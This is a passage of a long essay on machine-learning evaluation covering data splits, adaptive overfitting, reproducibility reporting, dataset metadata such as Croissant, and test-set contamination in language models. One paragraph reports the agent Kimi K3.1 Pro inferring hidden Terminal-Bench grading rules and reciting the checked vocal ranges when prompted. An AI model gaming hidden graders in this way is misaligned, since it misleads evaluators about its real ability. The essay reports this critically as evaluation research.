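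Søgaard and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should have several independent test sets, and that a team without them should use biased splits instead of random ones. They raise the same objection to cross-validation, which Szymański and Gorman proposed in a follow-up, because its estimates are valid only if the available datasets are representative.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gorman and Bedrick ask whether one tagger is better than another on this kind of text, and noise from a single split can lead to the wrong answer. Søgaard and colleagues ask how well a model will do on the text people use it on next, and reshuffling old articles can't measure that. Apart from their test of the tagger with a missing layer, Søgaard and colleagues did little to check whether random splits rank models incorrectly, because they used only one model for each task.

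Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, examined both scores and rankings on morphological segmentation, the task of cutting words into meaningful parts ("avocados" into "avocado" and "s"). They tested four kinds of model on data from 19 languages. For each language, they set aside 10% to 50% of the words as a new test sample, then split the rest 9:1 into training and evaluation sets, either at random or adversarially. They then checked whether results on the evaluation set predicted results on the new sample.

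| New test sample | Split of the remaining words | Same ranking on both sets | Scores on the evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 91.5% | About right |
| Random | Adversarial | 90.3% | Too low |
| Adversarial | Random | 78.7% | Too high by 0.15 on average |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 75.8% | Too high by 0.09 on average |

Adversarial splits gave more accurate scores when the new sample was unusual, and random splits did when it was not. Random splits predicted the ranking slightly better in both cases. This partly supports both sides, since the scores from random splits can be too high while their rankings remain useful.

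The evidence for random splits is weaker than it looks, though. Liu and Dorr drew the new samples from the same small datasets, so a random evaluation set will resemble a random new sample. One model also led the others by about 0.12, so the best model was easy to identify with any split. Random splits had a ranking advantage of only one to three percentage points, and Liu and Dorr do not extend their conclusion to other tasks.

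### Rebuilding the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Reusing one test set for years can cause adaptive overfitting. The most direct way to look for it is to score the old models on a new test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, did this for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A wide range of neural networks scored 4 to 10 points lower on the new test set than on the original.

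The follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added ImageNet and more models. For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original makers had used, and two graduate students did the labelling. For ImageNet, it took 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. All models scored lower, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are five of the ImageNet models:

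| Model | Accuracy on the original set | Accuracy on the new set | Rank, original | Rank, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

To explain the drop, the researchers divide it into three parts. Let *S* be the original test set, *D* the source it came from, *S′* the new test set and *D′* its source:

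$$\text{err}_S - \text{err}_{S'} = \underbrace{(\text{err}_S - \text{err}_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(\text{err}_D - \text{err}_{D'})}_{\text{different source}} + \underbrace{(\text{err}_{D'} - \text{err}_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

Chance cannot explain a drop of 11 points, because the 95% margin of error on 10,000 images is at most one point. The remaining explanations are adaptive overfitting and a difference between the two sources.

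If adaptive overfitting were the main cause, newer models should lose more than older ones, because their designers had more years of test scores to learn from. The opposite happened. The accuracies fit these lines closely:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{original} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{original} - 20.2$$

An ImageNet model with 75% accuracy on the original test set would get about 63.1% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get about 68.6%. The five-point lead grows to about 5.6 points. On CIFAR-10, a four-point lead grows to almost seven.

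The researchers therefore attribute the lower scores to the new images, which were slightly harder despite the care taken in choosing them. When they built a test set from only the easiest candidate images, the models got almost exactly their original scores. A small difference in how strictly people select images can evidently change every score by ten points.

This is good evidence that years of reuse did not spoil the ranking of image classifiers on these two benchmarks. It is indirect because it can only detect overfitting that is greater in newer models. If every model had gained the same few points from reuse, the lines would look the same. Both original test sets are also large, with 10,000 and 50,000 images, and adaptive overfitting should be much worse on a test set as small as E-DAIC's.

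Absolute accuracy scores did not carry over to new images from nearly the same source. Rankings held up far better. Clearly better models usually stayed ahead, but small leads at the very top were unreliable. PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the original ImageNet set, but the two were within 0.1 points of each other on the new one. The tagger results also showed that small leads can be unreliable.

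### One split, repeated splits or a fixed set of several

Using one fixed split takes the least compute, because teams train once and can copy older scores if the other conditions match. It works well if the test set is large, as for ImageNet, or if training takes a lot of compute. It may also be the only sensible choice if the task has one natural dividing line, such as a date. It works badly for small datasets, where the choice of test items can determine the ranking.

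Repeated random splits reduce the noise that comes from relying on a single split, and a team can use the spread in scores to judge whether a lead is reliable. But if every paper draws its own splits, nobody can compare two methods item by item without rerunning both. The splits also need a grouping key, or related examples will leak between the training and test sets.

**A fixed set of several splits** combines most of the advantages. The benchmark's makers publish the lists for five or ten splits, and every team reports its score on each. Readers can then compare two papers' methods on the same items, split by split, and see whether one method consistently scores higher. Prechelt's three orderings of each Proben1 problem, OpenML's ten folds and the five splits in TextEE are examples. This seems the best default for small and medium-sized datasets. Each method needs five or ten training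 runs, which is trivial for a table of 1,000 rows but prohibitive for a large neural network.

Using several splits of one dataset does not protect against adaptive overfitting, because most items are test items in at least one split. With 20 random splits that each hold out 10%, about 88% of the items appear in a test set at least once. A team that tunes its method on one split has already used test items from the others.

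Benchmark makers can set some items aside before drawing any splits, and collect a second test set from another source if they can afford it, as Søgaard and colleagues recommend. Judging by the rebuilt ImageNet test set, even a careful copy will probably be harder or easier than the original, so results on a second test set need their own column in the table, with the older methods rerun on that set.

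## Open data releases and reporting rules

Benchmark makers can publish an exact split, but they can't make later researchers say whether they used it. Since 2019, the main artificial-intelligence conferences have asked researchers to release their data and code, and some also ask how they divided the data. Researchers now share far more data and code than they did a decade ago, but their reporting of splits has improved much less.

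### What papers shared from 2014 to 2024

The largest count of these practices, which appeared in June 2026, covers 56,800 papers published between 2014 and 2024 at five conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS). The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer questions about the text of each paper, such as whether the paper links to its own code. They refined the questions on 400 hand-coded papers, then checked the model's answers against hand coding of 160 papers drawn at random from the full set.

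| Share of papers with experiments | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| Share their code | 13% | 69% |
| Do both | 11% | 64% |
| Follow at least five of seven reporting practices | 8% | 43% |

The seven practices are using open data, sharing code, specifying the split, giving pseudocode, and describing the hardware, the software versions and the experiment's settings.

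The rate of open data started high partly because a paper counts as having open data if it uses a well-known public dataset, which requires no new release. Code sharing, which takes work, grew by 56 percentage points.

The figures for code are probably a little too high. The published accuracy rates imply that the model found shared code in 81 of the 160 test papers, while the human coders found it in 74. In one mistake, the model counted a 2022 NeurIPS paper as sharing code because "Yes" was ticked next to a question about including code on the conference's checklist. The human coder did not accept the tick as evidence. The model also couldn't check whether a link worked.

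The mix of conferences also changed. ICLR published 38 of the 1,206 papers from 2014 and 2,260 of the 12,026 from 2024. If ICLR authors share more code than others, the conference's growth explains part of the rise, though hardly most of it.

### Papers that specify their split

The share of papers that specify their split rose by 2.19 percentage points a year up to 2018, but by only 0.41 points a year from 2019. At these rates, the share rose by roughly 11 points over the decade.

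The accuracy rates imply that the human coders found a specified split in only 55 of the 160 test papers, or 34%. About half of the full set dates from 2022 or later, and the test papers are spread similarly across years, so the share of papers specifying a split was probably still below half in 2024.

Some of the other papers had no data to split, including a few that are purely theoretical and one that tests an optimisation method on 12 mathematical functions. The model also made more mistakes on this question than on most others, many of them by marking papers that used no validation set as incomplete.

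A bigger problem is that a paper can pass by reporting only proportions, such as "80/10/10", or only a random split and its seed. All four teams that split Ann's and Ben's film ratings would pass, although no two had the same split. The 34% is therefore roughly an upper bound on the share of papers whose text would let another team rebuild the split.

However, the model read only the text of each paper, so it missed splits that appear only in the code. Code sharing has grown more than fivefold, and the code that loads and divides the data shows details of the split that the paper leaves unclear. I suspect shared code has done more than better descriptions to make splits recoverable.

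At AAAI 2014, AAAI 2016 and IJCAI 2016, 34.2% of papers with at least one author from industry specified their split, compared with 28.5% of purely academic papers.

### Did checklists help?

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR has suggested an optional statement since 2022. All five conferences ask about code and data, but only NeurIPS, IJCAI and ICML ask about splits.

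The study behind the count compared how fast each of the seven practices spread before and after each of the five conferences introduced its checklist or statement. Growth was faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than the 17 or 18 expected if the checklists had no effect. Describing the hardware was the only practice that spread faster afterwards at all five conferences. Reporting of splits spread faster at NeurIPS, but not at the other two conferences that ask about it.

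This is good evidence that checklists did not start the trend, which began several years earlier, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. A practice that is already common has little room to grow, so growth in the use of open data would have slowed with or without a checklist. There was also no large conference without a checklist for comparison. Many researchers submit to several of these conferences, so the NeurIPS checklist may have changed habits at ICML long before ICML had its own.

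Pineau and colleagues' report on the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme found more shared code after the conference introduced its checklist. But code sharing was already rising, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from that trend.

The effect of a checklist also depends on what happens when an author answers "No". Conferences ask authors to share code and data but have not made it a condition of acceptance.

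### Reproducing 22 highly cited papers

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could reproduce published findings from what the original researchers had shared. They chose the ten most-cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, but dropped eight of the 30 because they could not realistically get the data or hardware needed.

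They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 papers and did not contact the original authors. If a paper came with code, they used it, and otherwise they wrote their own from the description. They counted each method run on each dataset as one experiment, and an experiment succeeded if it gave the same numbers or led to the same conclusion.

| What the original authors shared | All finished experiments succeeded | Some succeeded | None succeeded | No result |
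|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Gundersen and colleagues fully or partly reproduced 6 of the 7 papers with code and data (86%) and 5 of the 15 with data alone (33%).

Both rates come from very few papers, with 95% confidence intervals of 42% to nearly 100% for the first and 12% to 62% for the second. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear about 6% of the time. One classification also looks doubtful, because the list of individual papers marks a second paper with shared code as a failure but records no failed experiments for it. If that label were right, the rate for papers with shared code would be 5 of 7.

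"Reproduced" can also mean that few of a paper's experiments were repeated. Gundersen and colleagues finished every experiment for only three of the 22 papers, mostly because they ran out of time. For one paper with shared code, they finished one of ten experiments.

Four of the papers did not describe how the data had been divided into training, validation and test sets, and for five, the dataset online did not match the one in the paper. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced none of these papers. They did reproduce all four papers that did not specify random seeds.

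Only one paper with shared code failed, so at least three of the four failed papers with an undescribed split had not shared code. Their failure may have had as much to do with the missing code as with the split. The missing seeds were a fault in shared code, and most papers that shared code succeeded anyway. These results therefore don't show that an undescribed split prevents reproduction while a missing seed doesn't.

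Gundersen and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to predict whether they had reproduced a paper, using 20 types of problem as inputs. It was right 91% of the time, but they tested it on the same 22 papers they had trained it on. With nearly as many inputs as papers, a high score was almost guaranteed.

### From 22 papers to 56,800

The 2026 count uses the two rates to estimate what share of all the papers with experiments another team could reproduce. Its published results match this formula, in which papers without open data count as zero:

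$$\text{estimated rate} = 0.86 \times \text{share with code and data} + 0.33 \times \text{share with data only}$$

In 2014, 11% of papers had both open data and open code and 57% had only open data, which gives 28%. In 2024, the shares were 64% and 27%, which gives 64%.

Nobody reran those papers, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the 22 attempts behind it. The figure for 2024 would be about 30% if both rates were at the low ends of their confidence intervals, and about 80% if both were at the high ends. The rates also come from highly cited papers published from 2012 to 2016, which may be easier or harder to reproduce than current work with very large models.

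The upward direction of the change is much more certain than its size. The estimate rises as long as papers that share code and data are at least roughly as reproducible as papers that share only data, which is hard to doubt.

Shared code also makes it easier to rerun older methods instead of copying their scores. The obvious place to improve is the 27% of papers in 2024 that used open data but shared no code, since privacy and licensing rarely prevent authors from sharing code.

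### Dataset repositories

Shared data has to stay findable and unchanged. Writing as curators of the UCI repository, Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues found in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) that machine-learning datasets are often available only from GitHub or a researcher's own website. They recommend a persistent identifier, such as the DOI that journals give to articles, which keeps leading to the dataset even if its web address changes. Kaggle and Hugging Face, two large hosts of datasets, can issue DOIs.

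People using the same dataset identifier can still have different files. Iris, a small table of flower measurements, is one of the most widely used datasets in the field, and after years of use, researchers noticed that several versions were in circulation. In one, the petal length of the 90th flower is 5 instead of 4. In another, errors in the 35th and 38th flowers make their measurements identical, so a random split can put one in the training set and its copy in the test set. With a fifth of the 150 flowers held out for testing, each test flower accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

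Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to enforce version numbers and change logs, and to give each dataset a named contact who can answer questions and correct errors.

Corrections don't always reach users. The UCI repository's documentation for a 1994 dataset on German bank customers mixes up or wrongly describes the codes for eight variables. For example, the code listed as "owns a home" means "rents". A researcher worked out the correct codes from older publications and donated a corrected dataset in 2019 under a new name, but the original is still widely used. The errors don't necessarily change a classifier's score, because the numbers in the file could be the same under either description, but they would mislead anyone who used the data to study how a model treats tenants.

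### How Croissant records a split

Most documentation of datasets is ordinary text, which programs can't reliably use. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, introduced a standard file format for describing datasets that software can read. A Croissant file normally contains no data. It describes the data in four layers:

- general information, such as the name, licence and version
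- the files, with their addresses and checksums
- the structure, such as which column or folder holds the images and which holds the labels
- the meaning of the parts for machine learning, including splits and labels

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) explains how to record a split, using COCO as the example. The metadata file lists the names "train", "val" and "test" and links each to a standard meaning, so a program can match "train" in one dataset with "training" in another. It also gives a rule for finding each image's split. For COCO, the rule uses the image's location, so an image inside "val2014.zip" belongs to the validation set. A program that needs only the validation images can therefore download just that file.

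This works for COCO's official split because the organisers put each part in its own archive, but it would not work for the Karpathy split, which divides the official validation images into three groups. To record those groups, someone would have to add a table that lists each image's group and point the Croissant file to it. The format allows this, but a description of the original COCO files doesn't include such a table.

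A dataset can also satisfy the specification without recording any split. The required entries include the name, description, licence, creator and publication date. A version is recommended but not required. Checksums are optional, although MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets with versions. MLCommons describes the machine-learning features, including splits, as experimental and subject to change.

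Some datasets keep growing after release. MLCommons gives the example of a file of stock prices that gains new rows every day. It advises the makers to mark such a dataset as "live", leave out the checksum for the changing file, and keep the same version number as long as the only change is new data. Two teams could then download the same version a month apart and get different rows, so they would have to agree on a cut-off date to compare their results.

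Even with a Croissant file, users can make their own split. Akhtar and colleagues demonstrate the format with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images officially split into 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their sample code uses the first 80% of the records for training. If the code loads all 70,000 images, that leaves 14,000 for testing.

Adoption has been fast. Akhtar and colleagues counted over 400,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions in 2024, and MLCommons (2026) reports 700,000. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML add the descriptions to the datasets they host, mostly by converting information they already have. The total therefore depends more on how many datasets these sites host than on how carefully dataset makers document their data, and it doesn't show how many descriptions record a split.

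Version 1.1, released in January 2026, can also record where each file or item came from and which steps produced it. For a dataset like MultiWOZ, where newer versions build on older ones, this record could show which corrections a copy includes.

### The NeurIPS rules for datasets

NeurIPS has a separate track for papers that present datasets or evaluation methods. In 2025, the track began to require authors to make their datasets available with a Croissant description, according to NeurIPS's *Instruction Guide*. It recommended hosting them on Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face or OpenML.

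The requirement remains in 2026, when the organisers renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets". NeurIPS now also requires a minimal set of entries from Croissant's responsible AI extension, which covers topics such as how people collected and labelled the data. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) write in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers will see a flag if these entries are missing. The organisers provide an online editor for the entries and a validator that checks the file. Submissions that consist of a program or simulated environment rather than a fixed dataset don't need dataset hosting.

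These rules are stricter than a checklist because a program can test whether the description exists and has the right form. They should prevent the most basic failures, such as a dataset that reviewers cannot download.

The rules do less for splits, because a valid Croissant description doesn't have to include one. The organisers could improve comparability with little effort by requiring authors to record a split or state that the dataset has none. The rules also apply only to papers that introduce datasets. Most author-defined and inherited splits come from papers that test a new method on someone else's dataset, and those authors don't have to publish a Croissant file for the split they made.

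### When a platform closes or changes

Repositories protect data from being lost when a researcher leaves a university or lets a website lapse, but they also concentrate the risk of loss in a few organisations. In 2024, Longjohn and colleagues named six widely used machine-learning repositories: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML, Papers with Code, TensorFlow Datasets and UCI. Papers with Code closed in 2025.

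Papers with Code, which belonged to Meta, linked papers to their code and kept leaderboards for thousands of benchmarks. In July 2025, its address began redirecting to GitHub. Archived copies of its data exist, but the leaderboards stopped taking new results, and links to them in older papers no longer lead to the original tables.

Some safety information was lost with the Papers with Code site. Its page for Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, had a warning that researchers should not use the dataset. The makers of Tiny Images had withdrawn it because it contained offensive content. Anyone who finds an old copy now has one fewer place to see that warning.

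The leaderboards mixed scores from different protocols, but they were a convenient index of papers that had used a benchmark, so teams could use them to find older methods to rerun.

In the same month, Hugging Face made a smaller change that broke many existing experiments. Until then, a dataset on the site could consist of a loading script, a program that downloaded the original files to the user's computer, processed them and assigned each item to a split. Running a stranger's program is a security risk, and version 4.0 of the company's "datasets" library stopped supporting these scripts. Code that relies on a loading script now fails with an error unless the user installs an older version of the library or somebody has converted the dataset to ordinary data files.

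Conversion usually improves comparability. A script could give different results when a source file changed or a link broke, while a converted copy gives everyone the same items and the same split. Datasets that nobody may redistribute, such as collections that each user has to obtain under a licence, are harder to convert. For those, the script was often the only shared record of how to get from the original files to the split. Teams can still read the script, but to use it they have to run it with old software or rewrite it and check the new version against the old one item by item.

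## Public and private test sets for language models

Publishing a fixed test set lets every team download the same items and check each other's scores, but this only works if those items stay out of the training data. A team that trains an image classifier chooses its training set file by file, but a team that trains a large language model collects trillions of words from the web, which may include any test set posted there.

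*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls it nearly inevitable that benchmark items will end up in developers' training data. Developers can search their training text for runs of words from a test and delete the matches, but this misses rephrased questions. Some benchmark makers add a canary string, a unique code that marks a file as test data so that developers can filter it out. This doesn't work if someone copies the questions without the code.

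Contamination raises scores. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, reports that deliberately adding complete test sets late in training substantially affected the final results.

### Contamination in four base models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measures contamination in four base models, which are trained only to continue text and have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and a new question, then stopping it once it has answered. In this study, the researchers let the models keep writing and compared what they wrote with the rest of the test set.

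A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer word for word, with none of it in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a programming problem from HumanEval and then wrote out the next four problems in the test set, in order, with their official solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble". The order suggests that the training text included a copy of the test file, not just scattered quotations from it.

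The researchers ran 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of leaked items in seven of them and then the average score on all 20.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| HumanEval+ (the same problems, more tests) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
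| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average score, leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last when leaked items count as wrong. But a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them, so the last row may understate its ability. ERNIE would still be ahead of Hy3-preview if it could have earned about two-thirds of its lost points without having seen the items, though these numbers don't show whether it could.

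The adjusted scores can also be too high. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval problems but has different reference solutions, so a model that had memorised the original solutions would rarely reproduce the new ones word for word. ERNIE therefore loses almost none of its score on HumanEval+, although it had evidently seen the problems. Likewise, the zeros for MATH-500 show only that this test detected no recitation by any model.

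The same researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as a programming agent on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, whose grading tests the agent doesn't see. On nine tasks, its reasoning included a possible hidden grading rule that was not in its instructions, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge identified these cases, so the counts are approximate. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for that task, it listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks.

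### MATH and its subsets

Teams also change test sets for reasons other than contamination. MATH, a collection of competition math problems with worked solutions, originally had 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, according to TensorFlow's *competition_math* listing. In 2023, OpenAI researchers wanted more problems for training a model to check solutions step by step, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set. The remaining 500 became a popular test set, usually called MATH-500.

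| | Training problems | Test problems | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 7,500 | 5,000 | 0.6 points |
| MATH-500 | 12,000 | 500 | 1.8 points |

The 12,000 training problems include 90% of the original 5,000-problem test set, so a model trained on them can be fairly tested only on the other 500. A team that trained on the original 7,500 can report scores on both the full test set and the 500 if it saved the model's answers to all 5,000 problems. A third version of the test set uses only the hardest problems, those at level 5.

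On 2 January 2025, Art of Problem Solving (2025), a company that teaches competition maths, sent a takedown notice to Hugging Face. It had found that over 10,000 of the 12,500 problems in MATH were nearly identical to problems on its own learning platform. Hugging Face disabled the dataset, and the *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* now opens with a notice that access is closed.

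Evaluation software that downloaded MATH from that address stopped working. In a GitHub discussion opened by Chenxi622, a contributor suggested loading another copy and filtering it for level-5 problems. Another user replied that he would "fork it and implement a custom solution". Such repairs can cause split drift, because nobody checks that the resulting versions contain the same problems.

### Tasks left out of SWE-bench Verified

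SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs. Each task consists of a bug report and the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the set is a human-checked part of a larger benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but several organisations have scored models on fewer.

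| Who ran the test | Model | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 477 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 500 |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Various | 484 |

The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Developers usually leave tasks out for technical reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists 23 tasks that could not run on the company's infrastructure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports runs on a fixed set of 477 tasks.

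Suppose a model solves 286 of 477 tasks, which is 60.0%. If it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set is 286/500, or 57.2%. If it would have solved them all, the score is 309/500, or 61.8%. In general, a team that solves *k* tasks and leaves out *m* of *N* has a full score in this range:

$$\frac{k}{N} \le \text{score on all tasks} \le \frac{k+m}{N}$$

When a score omits 23 of 500 tasks, the possible scores on the full set span 4.6 points. GPT-5's published score of 74.9% on 477 tasks would be between 71.5% and 76.1% on all 500. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on all 500, so GPT-5's lead could disappear if the omitted tasks were included.

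Leaving out a few SWE-bench Verified tasks probably doesn't change scores much. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks, and 11 of them have been solved in at least one run on the official leaderboard, so most of them are solvable. When Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score without the 16, it changed from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1's score would fall from 54.6% to 52.1%, the lowest it could be, if the tasks OpenAI left out counted as failures.

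*Introducing Claude 4* compares Anthropic's models with OpenAI's and says in an appendix that the OpenAI scores cover only 477 tasks. OpenAI published the list of those tasks, so anyone with task-by-task results for a Claude model could rescore it on the same 477.

How a model attempts the tasks can affect its score more than leaving some tasks out. Anthropic also reported a "high compute" result for Sonnet 4, for which it generated several fixes per task, discarded those that broke visible tests, and used another model to pick the best. This raised the score from 72.7% to 80.2%.

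### Date windows and revised question sets

To deal with contamination, LiveCodeBench records the date each of its programming-contest problems appeared, so a developer can test a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ends. Each release adds new problems. The first had 400 problems from May 2023 to March 2024, and the sixth had 1,055, running to April 2025.

However, models have different cut-off dates, so their developers choose different windows. DeepSeek tested R1 on problems from August 2024 to January 2025, and Alibaba tested Qwen3 on problems from October 2024 to February 2025. The windows share four months, or roughly 180 problems at the average rate of about 44 a month. A score of 65% on those problems would have a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so even a comparison limited to the shared months would be rough.

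A window of recent problems also goes out of date. Problems from late 2024 were new to R1, but a model trained in 2026 may well have seen them and their solutions.

Other makers change the questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, had 3,000 when it came out in January 2025. Its makers cut it to 2,700 and then to 2,500 within months. A model that answered 600 of the original 3,000 correctly would score 20%. If it had got all 500 of the removed questions wrong, perhaps because their official answers were mistaken, the same model would score 24% on the final set.

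FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI, has changed several times. The unofficial reference site systems-analysis.ru lists collections of 119, 147, 180, 197 and 300 problems between October 2024 and February 2025, followed by 50 harder ones called Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI's own tests of its o3 model gave different results from Epoch AI's, possibly because OpenAI used the set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used a later set of 290. Epoch AI also suggests that OpenAI may have used better tools or more computing power, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the problems.

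### Who has seen the private items

Test items can be kept private so that they don't end up in training data. For ordinary benchmarks, an evaluation server keeps the labels private and scores the predictions that people submit. Commercial language models are harder to test this way because they run on their developer's computers, so the tester has to send the questions to the company being tested. The company doesn't receive the official answers, but it could keep the questions and work out the answers itself.

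The table shows how three benchmarks handle this.

| Hidden items | Who holds them | Who else may have seen them | Who can score a model on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, private set (120 tasks) | ARC Prize | In theory, nobody | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (120 tasks) | ARC Prize | Companies whose models ARC Prize tests | ARC Prize |
| SWE-bench Pro, non-public tasks (1,134) | Scale AI | Companies whose models Scale AI tests | Scale AI |
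| FrontierMath, version 2 (326 problems) | Epoch AI | OpenAI, which has access to a subset, and companies whose models Epoch AI tests | Epoch AI, and OpenAI on its subset |

**ARC-AGI** is a series of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid being transformed and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the semi-private tasks could leak because ARC Prize sends them to commercial models. ARC Prize requires the companies that run these models not to retain the data, but outsiders can't confirm that they comply. The private set is safer because entrants in the yearly competition submit programs that run offline, so the puzzles never leave the organisers' control.

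That competition has now reached its goal for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set in results released on 4 December. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. With 120 tasks, a score of 91.25% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The winning programs are open source, so others can study them and run them on the public puzzles, but only the organisers can repeat the private test.

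The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. When ARC Prize (2026) launched it in March, the best AI systems scored 0.26%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with the organisers' standard software around the model, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a different setup, called a Provider Adapter. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. The 37-point difference came from how the model was run, so keeping the test items secret did not prevent it.

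A headline score may come entirely from public items. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent software had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% on "ARC-AGI-3", a name that covers both hidden games and easier public ones. To compare such a score with GPT-6 Astra's, a reader has to know which games it covers and who ran the test. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it tested the model on the hidden set through its own process.

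**SWE-bench Pro** came into wide use because of problems with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct fix, and a second model checked that it did not reveal too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task after seeing only its identifier. The experiment shows that contamination exists, but not how much it raised scores, because OpenAI did not report how many tasks were affected.

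OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed. They judged 82 of these (59.4%) so flawed that they were extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task never mentions. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97.0% as of September 2026. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. One likely explanation is that the model memorized the original fixes. Newer models may also be better at guessing a project's conventions, or somebody may have repaired the tests.

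OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Vals AI has archived the benchmark because scores are too close to the maximum.

In its place, OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks. The software company Tessl describes the full benchmark as 1,865 tasks from public, held-out and commercial code. OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in the public part, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI later audited those tasks too and withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. By the time of the audit, the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

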